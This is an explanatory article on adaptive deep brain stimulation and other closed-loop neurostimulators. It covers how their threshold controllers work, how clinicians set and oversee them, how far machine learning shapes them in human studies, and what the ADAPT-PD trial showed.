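# Oversight of Machine Learning Controllers in Closed-Loop Brain and Nerve Stimulators

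## What are closed-loop stimulators, and how do they adjust themselves?

A closed-loop stimulator is a medical device, usually implanted, that measures a signal from the body and adjusts its electrical stimulation in response. Doctors use them to treat Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and chronic pain. The electrodes lie in or on the brain, along the spinal cord or around a nerve in the neck, and thin wires connect them to a battery-powered unit under the skin. Older stimulators are mostly open-loop, meaning they deliver the settings a clinician programmed until someone changes them.

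Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends electrical pulses through electrodes surgically placed deep in the brain. In Parkinson's disease, the usual targets are the subthalamic nucleus and the internal part of the globus pallidus, two small structures in the circuits that control movement. The disease reduces the supply of the chemical dopamine to those circuits, which makes patients slow and stiff and often causes a tremor. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, the pulses block the abnormal nerve signals that cause these symptoms. The manufacturer Medtronic (2025) reports that more than 185,000 people have received its DBS devices since 1987, for Parkinson's disease and other conditions.

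Conventional DBS, called continuous DBS, delivers pulses of the same strength day and night, even though the patient's condition changes. Most people with a DBS implant for Parkinson's disease also take levodopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, and its effect comes and goes with each dose. A setting strong enough to relieve stiffness before the first tablet of the day may be too strong once the tablet works, because the combined effect of drug and stimulation can cause dyskinesia (involuntary, often writhing movements). Strong stimulation can also slur speech. A weaker setting that suits the hours when the drug is working may undertreat the patient when it wears off. In an interview with Hannon (2026), in *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's*, the Stanford neurologist Helen Bronte-Stewart, who led the development of an adaptive system with Medtronic,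 compared fixed stimulation to taking two blood pressure medicines without ever measuring the pressure. Patients can adjust the strength themselves within limits, using a handheld controller, but they can hardly do so every hour, and they can't do it while asleep.

Adaptive DBS hands that adjustment to the device. For this it needs a signal that rises and falls with the symptoms.

### The signal

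The electrodes that deliver the pulses can also record. They pick up the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of nearby neurons, which is very faint. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods of ADAPT-PD, the trial behind Medtronic's US approval. It reports that the rhythm clinicians chose for control averaged about two millionths of a volt in patients off their medication.

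In Parkinson's disease, the most important part of the signal is beta power, the strength of rhythms at about 13 to 30 cycles per second. Beta power tends to be high when the patient is slow and stiff, and both levodopa and stimulation lower it, but it is still an indirect measure of symptoms. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), reports that beta activity explains only 17 to 20% of the differences in motor severity between patients. The review also notes that a controller relies instead on moment-to-moment changes within one person. Beta power is less closely linked to tremor than to slowness and stiffness.

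Not everyone has a usable signal. Clinicians in ADAPT-PD found one in about 85% of participants on medication and 92% off it, but these figures are probably too high because some clinicians had checked for a signal before enrolling people. Clinicians could choose any peak between 8 and 30 cycles per second, and about a fifth of the peaks they found on medication were below the beta range. "Beta power" in a commercial device is therefore a slightly loose name for the power in a band five cycles per second wide around whichever peak the clinician selected.

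### The loop

*Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, a tutorial whose authors include staff of the manufacturers Medtronic and Saluda Medical, compares adaptive DBS to a home thermostat. A thermostat measures the temperature, checks it against a setting and turns the heating up or down, and the room's new temperature becomes the next measurement. The stimulator's loop has the same four parts.

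1. The sensor samples the local field potential, 250 times a second in Medtronic's device, and a calculation called a Fourier transform splits the recording into its component rhythms. The result is a single number, the power in the chosen band.
2. The controller, an algorithm running inside the implant, compares that number with one or two thresholds and works out whether the stimulation should go up, go down or stay put.
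3. The stimulator carries out the change.
4. The patient's brain responds. More stimulation generally lowers beta power, the electrode records the lower power, and the loop begins again.

Stimulation counteracts the change in the signal that triggered it, so the loop tends to correct itself. Medication and sleep also lower beta power, and heartbeats or body movements can leave artifacts in the recording that are unrelated to brain activity. The controller responds only to the measured power, so it reduces stimulation by the same amount whether a drop comes from medication taking effect or from a measurement fault.

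The controller is also allowed to change only a few settings. Marks and colleagues divide a dose of stimulation into its amplitude (the strength of the pulses), its timing and waveform, and its location. In commercial adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease, the controller adjusts the amplitude, measured in milliamperes (mA), and the clinician fixes everything else.

### The single-threshold and dual-threshold rules

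Medtronic's device offers two control rules, and they work on very different timescales.

The single-threshold rule reacts quickly. The clinician sets one threshold for beta power. If the power stays above it for a short onset time, which the clinician sets between 200 and 500 milliseconds, the device raises the stimulation amplitude to an upper limit. If the power stays below the threshold, the device returns the amplitude to a lower limit. Each change takes a quarter of a second by default, so stimulation reaches the upper limit roughly 450 to 750 milliseconds after the power first crosses the threshold. The device then ignores the signal for about half a second so that electrical disturbance from the change doesn't trigger another one. Engineers call this switching between two amplitudes "bang-bang" control.

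The rule acts this quickly because beta power comes in bursts, and researchers have linked bursts longer than about half a second to symptoms. Stimulation changes only after a burst outlasts the onset time, so the rule can only cut long bursts short. It ignores brief ones, which also occur in normal brain activity. In a patient with electrodes on both sides of the brain, a threshold crossing on one side changes the stimulation on both. Medtronic chose this design because a change on one side briefly interrupts sensing on the other, which could then miss a burst.

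The dual-threshold rule tracks the slower changes caused by medication. Stimulation amplitude rises gradually when beta power is above an upper threshold, falls gradually when it is below a lower one, and stays constant in between. By default a rise takes 2.5 minutes and a fall takes 5, and the clinician can set either from 1 to 10 minutes. These slow ramps also make the device less sensitive to passing artifacts, since a few seconds of bad signal can change the output only slightly.

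Koeglsperger and colleagues report that clinicians often favour the dual-threshold rule, partly because it has fewer programming constraints and behaves much like the continuous DBS they already know when its limits are set close together. The single-threshold rule may suit sudden events such as freezing of gait, when a patient's feet seem stuck to the floor. This is largely a hypothesis, since the two rules have so far given similar clinical results.

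### One cycle of the dual-threshold rule

Suppose a clinician using the slow rule has set stimulation limits of 2.2 and 2.7 mA and power thresholds of 250 and 500 in the device's own units (invented but plausible numbers), and has left the ramp times at their defaults of 2.5 minutes up and 5 minutes down. If the ramp time is the time needed to cross the whole 0.5 mA range, the amplitude rises at 0.2 mA per minute and falls at 0.1 mA per minute.

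The patient sleeps with beta power around 200 and the amplitude at its lower limit, 2.2 mA. When she wakes at 7:00, the previous evening's levodopa has worn off, and beta power climbs to 380. That is inside the band, so the amplitude doesn't change. At 7:20 beta power reaches 560. The device waits a second or two to confirm the crossing, then starts to raise the amplitude. After a minute and a half the amplitude has reached 2.5 mA and beta power has dropped back under 500, so the device stops raising it. By 7:40 beta power has settled at 380 again, with the amplitude still at 2.5 mA.

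At 8:15 the morning tablet takes effect and beta power falls to 210. The amplitude then falls by 0.1 mA per minute and reaches 2.2 mA three minutes later. It goes no lower, although beta power stays under 250 for the next two hours. When the tablet wears off towards noon and beta power rises above 500, the amplitude starts rising again. If beta power stayed high, the amplitude would reach 2.7 mA after two and a half minutes and stay there.

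Beta power was 380 at both 7:00 and 7:40, but the amplitude was 2.2 mA the first time and 2.5 mA the second. When beta power is inside the band, the amplitude depends on how the signal got there, so anyone who wants to know why the device delivered a particular amplitude needs the signal's history as well as the current reading. The controller's range is also narrow, with an upper limit less than 25% above the lower one, and it cannot go outside those limits whatever the signal does.

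### The main devices

Adaptive DBS is one of the newer types of closed-loop stimulator. The table lists the main devices and the dates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them. The last two rows cover the two adaptive DBS systems and are the only ones that include the date of the CE mark, the certification that allows sale in Europe. The row for Newronika's system shows only the CE mark date.

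| Device | Target | Signal | Automatic action | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroPace RNS, for epilepsy | The area of the brain where seizures start | Electrical activity of the brain | Delivers short bursts when it detects a seizure-like pattern | FDA 2013 |
| LivaNova AspireSR and successors, for epilepsy | Vagus nerve in the neck | Heart rate | Delivers extra stimulation when the heart rate rises quickly | FDA 2015 |
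| Saluda Evoke, for chronic pain | Spinal cord | Response of nerve fibres to each pulse | Adjusts the amplitude to hold that response near a target | FDA 2022 |
| Medtronic Inceptiv, for chronic pain | Spinal cord | Response of nerve fibres to stimulation | Adjusts the amplitude as the response changes | FDA April 2024 |
| Medtronic BrainSense Adaptive DBS, for Parkinson's disease | Subthalamic nucleus or globus pallidus | Power in a band around the beta range | Moves the amplitude by one of the two threshold rules | CE January 2025, FDA February 2025 |
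| Newronika AlphaDBS, for Parkinson's disease | Deep brain structures | Local field potential | Adjusts stimulation to the recorded signal | CE March 2025 |

The signals differ in how directly they reflect the illness. The responsive neurostimulation (RNS) device monitors the brain's electrical activity with up to three detection tools, which measure features such as how jagged the recorded line is and how much area it covers. A physician tunes these tools to the patterns that come before each patient's seizures. Vagus nerve stimulators rely on a less direct sign, a racing heart, which accompanies many seizures but also occurs when a person climbs stairs.

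Closed-loop spinal cord stimulators for pain record the evoked compound action potential, which is the combined electrical response of the nerve fibres that a pulse has just activated, rather than pain itself. The spinal cord moves towards or away from the electrodes when a person coughs or stands up, so a fixed pulse then activates too many fibres or too few. Older open-loop devices could therefore give an uncomfortable jolt, and MedTech Dive, a trade publication, noted that this drove some users to choose a weaker and less effective setting. The closed loop uses the recorded response to steady the dose, though a steady dose may not relieve the pain. Marks and colleagues point out that even the steadiness is approximate, because the cord's movement also changes how strongly the electrodes pick up the response.

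BioWorld dated the CE mark of Medtronic's adaptive DBS system to January 13, 2025, and Newronika (2025), a company in Milan, announced its own that March. When Newronika (2026) announced certification of its system's latest version on July 14, 2026, G-MedTech's *Newronika Receives CE Mark for αDBS Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation System* called this the first approval of a system that continuously senses and adjusts, which the earlier dates contradict. The 2026 certification added a link to the company's cloud platform for neural data. In the United States, Newronika had permission in early 2025 to run a pivotal trial but not to sell the system. In August 2026, NeuroPace (2026) was still preparing to meet the FDA about extending its existing device, RNS, to generalized epilepsy, in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start.

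It is unclear how many people use adaptive DBS. When Medtronic announced its FDA approval, it said more than 40,000 patients worldwide had its Percept implants and called the event the largest launch of brain-computer interface technology ever. Those implants could run the adaptive mode, but only for patients who had Parkinson's disease and whose clinicians turned it on, and the figure doesn't show how many did use it. In June 2026, Florin and Kühn (2026) wrote in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson disease* that the method had entered routine clinical practice, while Koeglsperger and colleagues had described its uptake two months earlier as still at an early stage. These descriptions could both be accurate if many hospitals now offer the treatment but few patients have tried it.

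### Who sets what

Three parties share control of such a device. The manufacturer writes the rule, including how to calculate beta power and the limits on how far anyone else can adjust the rule. The clinician fits the rule to the patient, and the patient gets a few controls.

The clinician does more than the word "automatic" suggests. In ADAPT-PD, the clinician began by setting limits on the stimulation amplitude. The upper limit was the highest amplitude that controlled symptoms safely and with few side effects while the patient was off medication. The lower limit was the smallest amplitude that still controlled symptoms while the patient was on medication. The trial required a lower limit that gave acceptable relief because earlier experiments had let the amplitude fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes came back.

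The dual thresholds were then derived from the stimulation limits. The clinician set stimulation to its *lower* limit, averaged beta power over 30 seconds with the patient off medication, and used the result as the *upper* threshold. The same measurement at the upper limit gave the lower threshold. Beta power at minimum stimulation reflects too little treatment for that patient, so stimulation should increase when beta power rises above that level. For the single-threshold rule, clinicians took one reading with stimulation off and one at the upper limit, and set the default threshold three quarters of the way between them.

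This is one of several ways to set the thresholds. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe another, which places the upper of the dual thresholds a fifth of the signal's range below its peak, the lower one a fifth above its baseline, and the single threshold halfway between peak and baseline. Nobody has established which method is best, and beta power drifts with medication and as the disease progresses, so clinicians have to revisit the thresholds. In ADAPT-PD, the adjustment phase alone could last two months.

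The limits are the main protection, because they keep the amplitude between two values that a clinician has tried out on that patient, whatever the controller does. The amplitude can still be wrong at a given moment. A lower limit that was comfortable while levodopa was working may be too low without it. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient reported that his device kept dropping to its lower limit for weeks.

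Patients with adaptive DBS can generally switch modes, adjust the level slightly or stop stimulation, while RNS patients can suspend treatment by holding a magnet near the implant. Marks and colleagues use two engineering phrases to describe how roles change. With continuous DBS the clinician is "in the loop", because every change passes through a person. With adaptive DBS the clinician is "on the loop", because the device makes the changes while the clinician sets the bounds, reads the logs and steps in when something looks wrong. Marks and colleagues insist that fewer visits do not reduce the clinician's responsibility. The clinician also chooses the fallback mode, which the device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. In adaptive DBS this is often plain continuous stimulation.

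### Locked, learned and continuously learning algorithms

The word "adaptive" invites a misunderstanding. In adaptive DBS the amplitude adapts. The rule that governs it does not.

A locked algorithm does not change in use unless someone installs a new version, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Both threshold rules are locked even though a clinician can change the thresholds, because the thresholds are inputs to the rule. The RNS device is slightly less clear-cut because some of its detection thresholds move by themselves as it compares the last moments of brain activity with a longer stretch of recent recording. But the formula for that comparison stays fixed, so the same recording would produce the same detections next year.

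A learned controller uses a rule that was at least partly fitted to data by machine learning rather than written by hand by an engineer. A learned controller can also be locked. A company could train one on recordings from a thousand patients, freeze it and install it. It would then behave as predictably from day to day as a threshold rule, though it might be much harder to explain.

A continuously learning algorithm keeps changing its own rule while the patient uses the device. The same signal could then lead to one amplitude in March and another in June, even if no one had installed a new version and no clinician had been involved. Marks and colleagues stated in 2026 that available neurostimulators have no embedded artificial intelligence, locked or otherwise.

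## How much of the control is learned in devices used on people?

Very little of the control is learned in devices used on people. In the adaptive stimulators on sale, engineers write the control rule and clinicians set its thresholds. In several research trials, machine learning helped choose the brain signal for the device to follow, but a simple threshold then controlled the stimulation. The clearest exception is a 2023 study at Duke University, in which a trained neural network chose the stimulation amplitude for four people with Parkinson's disease. The network controlled their stimulation for about 15 hours in total, all during clinic visits.

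Controllers differ in how much of the rule comes from data, and it helps to separate four degrees.

1. In a hand-tuned rule, an engineer writes the formula and a clinician sets the thresholds from a few short measurements.
2. In a data-selected rule, the formula is still a threshold, but a computer analysis of the patient's recordings picks the signal, the threshold or both.
3. In a controller trained offline, an algorithm fits the whole relationship between signal and stimulation to stored data. Engineers lock the result before the patient uses it.
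4. A controller that learns on the patient is a continuously learning algorithm.

Press material rarely makes these distinctions. If a controller counts as "learned" whenever machine learning shaped any part of its rule, "learned" covers both a large neural network and a single threshold set with the help of a statistics program.

### Hand-tuned rules

The threshold rules in commercial devices are tuned by hand, as were those in the ADAPT-PD trial. "Personalized" in the title of the trial's main report, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), refers to the clinician's choice of settings.

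Clinicians have worked in much the same way with Tourette syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds called tics. In *Responsive deep brain stimulation for the treatment of Tourette syndrome*, they tried longer pulses, higher frequencies or stronger currents when a patient's tics improved, and switched to another electrode contact when the tics did not improve. They chose the contact on clinical grounds, without input from the neurophysiology team, and based the responsive setting on the best continuous one.

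### The UCSF trial: data analysis picks the signal

In August 2024, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, a blinded randomized trial of adaptive DBS in four men. *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2023) had already described the method and its results in three patients. The team used the Summit RC+S, a research-only Medtronic implant that can record, stimulate and run simple adaptive rules.

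Surgeons placed electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus and on the surface of the brain, over the areas that handle movement and touch. In the three-patient group, a neurologist spent between 11 and 31 months optimizing continuous DBS, which made it a demanding treatment to compare against. Each patient named the symptom that still bothered him most. The team also tracked the opposite symptom (dyskinesia, for example, in a patient troubled by slowness) in case relieving one made the other worse.

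To find a control signal, the team first recorded each patient in the clinic, on and off levodopa and at a low and a high stimulation amplitude, for about 26 minutes in each of the four combinations. Patients then recorded at home during ordinary days, while wristbands scored slowness and dyskinesia every two minutes. One man's main problem was cramping in a leg, which a wristband can't measure, so he kept a diary instead.

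The analysis covered frequencies from 2 to 100 cycles per second at three recording sites. It combined statistical tests, regression and linear discriminant analysis. Linear discriminant analysis is a simple machine learning method that finds the weighted sum of measurements that best separates two categories, here symptom and no symptom. The team also checked how stimulation affected each candidate signal. A signal that changes the wrong way when the stimulation amplitude changes can make the loop switch back and forth while the symptoms stay the same.

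The best signal was gamma activity, a narrow rhythm at 65 to 70 cycles per second that had locked on to half the stimulation frequency. Gamma is strong when levodopa is working and dyskinesia is likely, so the controller lowers stimulation when gamma rises, the reverse of a beta rule. Beta power failed to track symptoms at home in four of the five brain hemispheres that Oehrn and colleagues studied. They suggest that even a low therapeutic amplitude of stimulation suppresses beta so much that little variation remains to follow. Adding beta to gamma raised the accuracy of symptom prediction only from 0.75 to 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the final trial, gamma was again the best marker in all four patients. This casts some doubt on commercial devices built around beta, but four patients are too few to settle the matter, and Oehrn and colleagues accept that beta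 may suit faster rules.

The implant ran very little of this analysis. It computed the power in the chosen gamma band, averaged it over at most a minute, compared the average with a threshold and looked up which of two amplitudes to use. A neurologist had set both amplitudes in advance. The researchers calculated a starting threshold that balanced missed symptoms against false alarms, then adjusted it by hand over days of home use. Where noise still caused false switches between amplitudes, they changed to a dual-threshold rule.

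NIH's *Self-adjusting brain pacemaker may help reduce Parkinson's disease symptoms* (2024) nonetheless reported that the treatment "uses machine learning to adjust the level of stimulation in real time". NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2024) likewise described a machine learning system that constantly measures brain activity and adjusts stimulation. The machine learning took place beforehand, on other computers. With a single signal, the implant's detector is just a threshold, though the wording has a technical defence because the detector has the form of a linear discriminant and can combine up to four signals. The first announcement also reversed the direction of control, describing more stimulation when drug levels are high, whereas the UCSF rule gave less.

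The team switched each patient between adaptive and continuous DBS at home, in random order and in blocks of a few days, without telling him which was on. In the three-patient group, each treatment totaled about a month. All four men in the final trial spent a smaller share of their time with their most bothersome symptom during adaptive DBS, according to *In Parkinson's, adaptive DBS better than standard DBS procedure* in Parkinson's News Today. Lead author Carina Oehrn told Live Science that the system cut the duration of motor symptoms in half (*Real-time brain stimulation slashes Parkinson's symptoms by half in trial*). Quality of life also improved.

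In the three-patient results, adaptive DBS shortened the time with the bothersome symptom in every patient but made the symptom significantly milder in only one. Most of these outcomes came from questionnaires that the patients filled in each night, and NIH reported that three of the four patients could often tell when they were on adaptive DBS. NIH attributed this to the improvement they noticed, which is plausible, but patients who think they are on the new treatment may also rate their day more generously. The wristbands provide some reassurance because they recorded smaller swings in symptoms in both of the preprint patients whose main problems they could measure.

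Across the three patients, adaptive DBS delivered on average 15% more energy than continuous DBS during waking hours and 35% more at night, so the benefit did not come from using less electricity. Gamma fades during sleep, and the rule responded to low gamma by raising stimulation, so the patients spent about 96% of the night at the higher amplitude. The team tested for worse sleep before the comparison began, and the final trial found no harm to sleep.

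### Walking, and a headline about AI

UCSF researchers next applied the same approach to walking, where the controller has to act within a fraction of a second. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026) searched every recording site and every band between 2.5 and 50 cycles per second for the signal that best showed when the opposite leg was swinging forward. The best site differed between patients, and even between the two sides of one patient's brain.

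The implant then ran a two-state classifier on that one band. It raised the stimulation amplitude from half the patient's usual setting to the full setting during the swing and lowered it afterwards. The team still refined the parameters by hand. Detection accuracy averaged only 18.6% above chance, and the device sometimes ended the high-amplitude period too early or too late.

Five patients tried the system in the clinic, where their steps became more symmetrical. Their steps also varied less in length and timing, but with only five people these changes were not statistically significant. Three patients then took part in a double-blind comparison at home, spending 8 to 10 days on each setting. Louie and colleagues report fewer falls than with continuous DBS, and no adverse events.

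Their paper came out on June 15, 2026, the same day as SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss AI brain 'pacemaker' helps Parkinson's patients walk* (2026). The Swiss story appears to be about Eduardo Moraud's group at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026) describe the group's system in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. The researchers search a patient's recordings for a frequency band whose power differs between sitting and walking. They choose one amplitude for general symptoms and another for walking, and the stimulator moves between them as the power in the band changes. They used data analysis to pick the signal, as researchers did at UCSF, but they don't describe an AI deciding how to stimulate.

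The evidence is also more limited than the headline suggests. Stimulating Brains' *Making DBS Respond to Everyday Movement*, a podcast interview with Moraud, describes recordings from 35 people but a feasibility study that tested only four, briefly and under supervision. Some of them did better with more stimulation while walking and others with less, which is a good reason to fit the rule to each person.

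### The Duke study: a trained network sets the amplitude

Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) went much further in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to choose actions that maximize a numerical reward. Earlier researchers had tried this for DBS in computer models of the brain, but the Duke team tried it on four patients with the Summit RC+S.

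Reinforcement learning needs a formal statement of the problem, in which time advances in steps, here of two seconds each.

- The state is what the controller knows. At step *t* it is the last ten readings of beta amplitude, *s*ₜ = (βₜ₋₉, …, βₜ), which cover about 20 seconds.
- The action *a*ₜ is a number from 0 to 1, the fraction of the patient's usual continuous amplitude to deliver next. The network could therefore never exceed the clinician's setting.
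- The reward *r*ₜ scores the result. If the next beta reading is below a chosen threshold, *r*ₜ = −0.3*a*ₜ. If it is at or above the threshold, *r*ₜ = −1 − 0.3*a*ₜ.
- The discounted return adds up the rewards over a session, *G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

A policy is a function that turns each state into an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

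The reward weighs symptoms against energy use, subtracting 1 point for high beta and 0.3 for full stimulation. Over a single step, full stimulation therefore scores higher than none if it lowers the chance of high beta by more than 30 percentage points. If half the amplitude would keep beta down equally well, the controller gets a higher reward for using half. People chose these penalties, but nobody specified which amplitude should follow which pattern of beta. The reward also leaves out how the patient feels or moves. The team measured hand speed, tremor and patient satisfaction only at the end of each session, which is too seldom to guide a decision made every two seconds, and used those measures to judge the controllers afterwards.

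These patients came in only about once a month and could not supply the unlimited practice that a simulated patient can, so the team trained the controllers on stored data. In the early visits, a controller picked amplitudes at random between a safe minimum and the full setting, and the system logged each state, action, reward and next state. From this log, a critic network learned to estimate the return from each action in each state, and an actor network adjusted its choices towards the actions that the critic scored highest. After every visit, the researchers added the new recordings to that patient's log, retrained the best networks or built new ones, and used offline policy evaluation to decide which to try next. Each patient tested two to four networks at a visit. All training happened between visits, so no network changed while it was controlling a patient's stimulation.

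Speed was another obstacle because the actor, which had two layers of 400 and 300 nodes, needed at least 120,000 multiplications per decision. The team used a method called policy distillation, training a smaller network with layers of 20 and 10 nodes to match the actor's outputs on the stored states and on copies of them with random noise added. The smaller network needs only a few hundred multiplications per decision.

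Both versions ran on a Windows tablet that sent each new amplitude to the implant over Bluetooth. The large network took 4.8 milliseconds on average and the small one 3.0, so either fitted easily into a two-second cycle. The small network's more useful gain was in consistency, with the standard deviation falling from about 32 milliseconds to under 2. An implant has far less computing power than a tablet, and Gao and colleagues left adapting the network to that limit for future work. The whole system ran for less than four hours before a battery needed charging.

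In every patient, both networks used significantly less stimulation energy than continuous DBS (20 to 55% less). Most comparisons of beta amplitude, hand speed, tremor and patient rating showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues call this "non-inferior", a stronger claim than their tests support. Tests on four patients in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes can easily miss a real difference, and non-inferiority requires a limit, set in advance, on how much worse the new treatment may be. Sessions with stimulation off did differ on most measures, so the tests could at least detect the loss of all treatment.

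A larger limitation is that the study compared the networks only with continuous DBS and with no stimulation, not with an ordinary adaptive rule, so it can't show that learning was responsible for the savings. Further work from Duke gives some reason to doubt that it was. In *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, the group of Dennis Turner, one of Gao's co-authors, describes a proportional-integral controller, a standard engineering formula that responds to how far beta power is from a target and how long the difference has lasted. The controller ran on a PC in a trial that had recruited six patients, and it too achieved similar clinical results with less power.

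### What followed

Few human tests of learned controllers have followed. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 239 studies published between 2000 and 2025, of which 73 dealt with adaptive DBS. Only 16 of the 239 used reinforcement learning, and the review describes such controllers as mostly validated in simulation. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) is a recent example. Validation was also weak across the full set of studies, with 13 testing their models prospectively and 14 testing them on outside data.

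When machine learning is used with patients, it usually interprets recordings and does not control the stimulation. In *Differential modulation of movement speed with state-dependent deep brain stimulation*, researchers gave 24 people with Parkinson's disease bursts of stimulation during especially fast or slow movements. Later movements sped up more after bursts during fast movements than after bursts during slow ones. The researchers also showed that a machine learning decoder could predict movement speed from brain signals, and proposed using one in future implants.

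Fleeting and colleagues report that NeuroPace has tested a vision transformer, a type of neural network originally developed for images, on brain recordings from its epilepsy implants. The network sorted recordings in a separate set, labelled by clinicians, with 96% accuracy. It is meant to help physicians review recordings and does not decide when the implant stimulates.

Fleeting and colleagues describe adaptive stimulation in psychiatry as a possible application that is still emerging. The improvement they report for depression, from a long-term response rate of about 50% to about 80%, came from using maps of each patient's brain connections to place the electrodes better. The closed-loop stimulators on sale for chronic pain use fixed rules.

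Plans for larger models are at an early stage. Wolf-Julian Neumann's team in Berlin wants decoders that draw on maps of brain connections and other people's recordings, so that they would work in a new patient without individual tuning. The team proposes using these decoders to steer stimulation when symptoms arise, an approach called adaptive circuit targeting, but Fleeting and colleagues write that it is not yet clinically feasible. Medtronic told the same meeting that AI should analyse the data from its sensing implants to find new signals, monitor patients' states and automate setup. Those uses could eventually give a controller better inputs, and even before then they would influence the settings a clinician chooses.

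### Learning on the patient

In devices used on people, the closest thing to live learning is automated programming, in which an algorithm helps find settings that then stay fixed. Modern stimulators offer far too many combinations of frequency, amplitude and pulse width to try them all, and Bayesian optimization is one way to search them. It fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far, selects the next one by balancing promising settings against unexplored ones, and updates the model with the result.

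That loop needs a score for each setting, and clinicians have no standard one. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a review of the engineering, describes a workaround in which the patient tries one setting after another and compares each with the last, as in an eye test. At UCSF, Doris Wang's team instead combined several features of walking into a single index and used a related statistical model to find each patient's best settings. In both cases the learning happens during the search for settings, and people can inspect the chosen settings before a patient goes home with them.

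Researchers have let an algorithm adjust stimulation without human intervention in animals. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, six rats performed a task that required switching between rules. After every trial, the algorithm added the rat's reaction time to its data, refitted its model and set a new amplitude within seconds. In all six rats, it settled on an amplitude that shortened reaction times. Reaction time suits this method well because each trial gives a clear score almost immediately, whereas relief from depression may take weeks to measure.

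*In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) proposes a reinforcement learning controller for Parkinson's disease that would be trained on a "brain-on-chip" model before use in a patient. It would then keep making small adjustments to its own parameters to suit the patient, with no further tuning by a neurologist. No patient data support the proposal, and Souei and colleagues still list safety constraints as an unsolved problem for reinforcement learning in live use.

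## What did the trials of approved devices show?

Medtronic's ADAPT-PD trial showed little more than that adaptive DBS works about as well as continuous DBS for most patients who tolerate it, and may work better for some. The evidence for closed-loop stimulators in epilepsy and chronic pain is stronger because their pivotal trials were randomized and double-blind, but only the pain trial compared closed-loop with open-loop stimulation.

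The most detailed public record of ADAPT-PD is FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025). It covers 85 people, of whom 68 were in the main group and 17 had electrodes that could steer the current in a chosen direction. The trial's main report, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, covers the main group. Medtronic began selling the adaptive feature in Japan in May 2020, seven months before the trial treated its first patient.

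### Who reached the comparison

All 68 participants already had a Medtronic implant and were stable on continuous DBS and medication. They spent about a month on continuous DBS as a baseline, and clinicians then had up to two months to set up and adjust the single-threshold and dual-threshold adaptive rules. Participants who could use both rules spent 30 days on each, in random order and without knowing which was running. The comparison with continuous DBS, which matters more to patients, was not randomized or blinded, because continuous DBS always came first and participants knew when they had switched to adaptive DBS.

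Fifteen people left before the end of the baseline month, ten of them because they had no usable brain signal. Stanslaski and colleagues attribute six of those cases to artifacts and four to a signal that was too weak or outside the permitted frequencies. The other five left for reasons such as travel, stress or having to go without medication. One more left after the baseline, leaving 52 people.

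Of those 52, three left for logistical reasons, clinicians could not set up either rule for two, and two did worse on both rules or could not tolerate them. Of the 45 people left for the evaluation, 30 used both rules, ten used only the dual-threshold rule, and five used only the single-threshold rule.

The trial evaluated a rule in a patient only if the rule seemed at least as effective as continuous DBS during the adjustment period and its side effects did not seriously interfere with daily life. The single-threshold rule failed this test in eight of the 43 people set up on it, and the dual-threshold rule failed in six of 46.

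Koeglsperger and colleagues, who include the ADAPT-PD investigator Alfonso Fasano, object that the analysis excluded a third of the original 68 participants because of intolerance or a poor signal. This is slightly overstated, because by FDA's list of reasons, about 14 of the 23 exclusions fit that description and the rest had more to do with the demands of the trial. The objection still holds for anyone deciding whether to try the treatment, because the results describe people who had already tried it and found it acceptable.

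### An endpoint revised during review

Patients kept a diary for at least three days in each period. For every half hour, they recorded whether they were asleep, "off" (symptoms poorly controlled) or "on" (symptoms well controlled), and whether they had troublesome dyskinesia. The main outcome was good "on" time, meaning hours "on" without troublesome dyskinesia.

Let *C* be a patient's daily average of good "on" time during continuous DBS and *A* the average during adaptive DBS. The patient counted as a success if

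*A* > *C* − *m*,

where *m* is the loss the trial was willing to accept. The goal for each rule was success in at least half of the participants.

The original plan set *m* at one standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary, calculated from the trial's own data. During its review, FDA found that this undermined the planned statistical test, which assumed that patients succeeded independently of one another and with the same probability. One patient's very bad result would increase the standard deviation and therefore *m*, making success easier for everyone else. The revised endpoint fixed *m* at two hours a day.

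With the two-hour limit, 91% of patients succeeded on the dual-threshold rule and 79% on the single-threshold rule. Koeglsperger and colleagues attribute these figures to the one-standard-deviation limit, but FDA's summary and the trial's main report both give them for the two-hour limit. The lead investigator, Bronte-Stewart, had earlier reported 95% and 92% in *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, apparently using the original limit.

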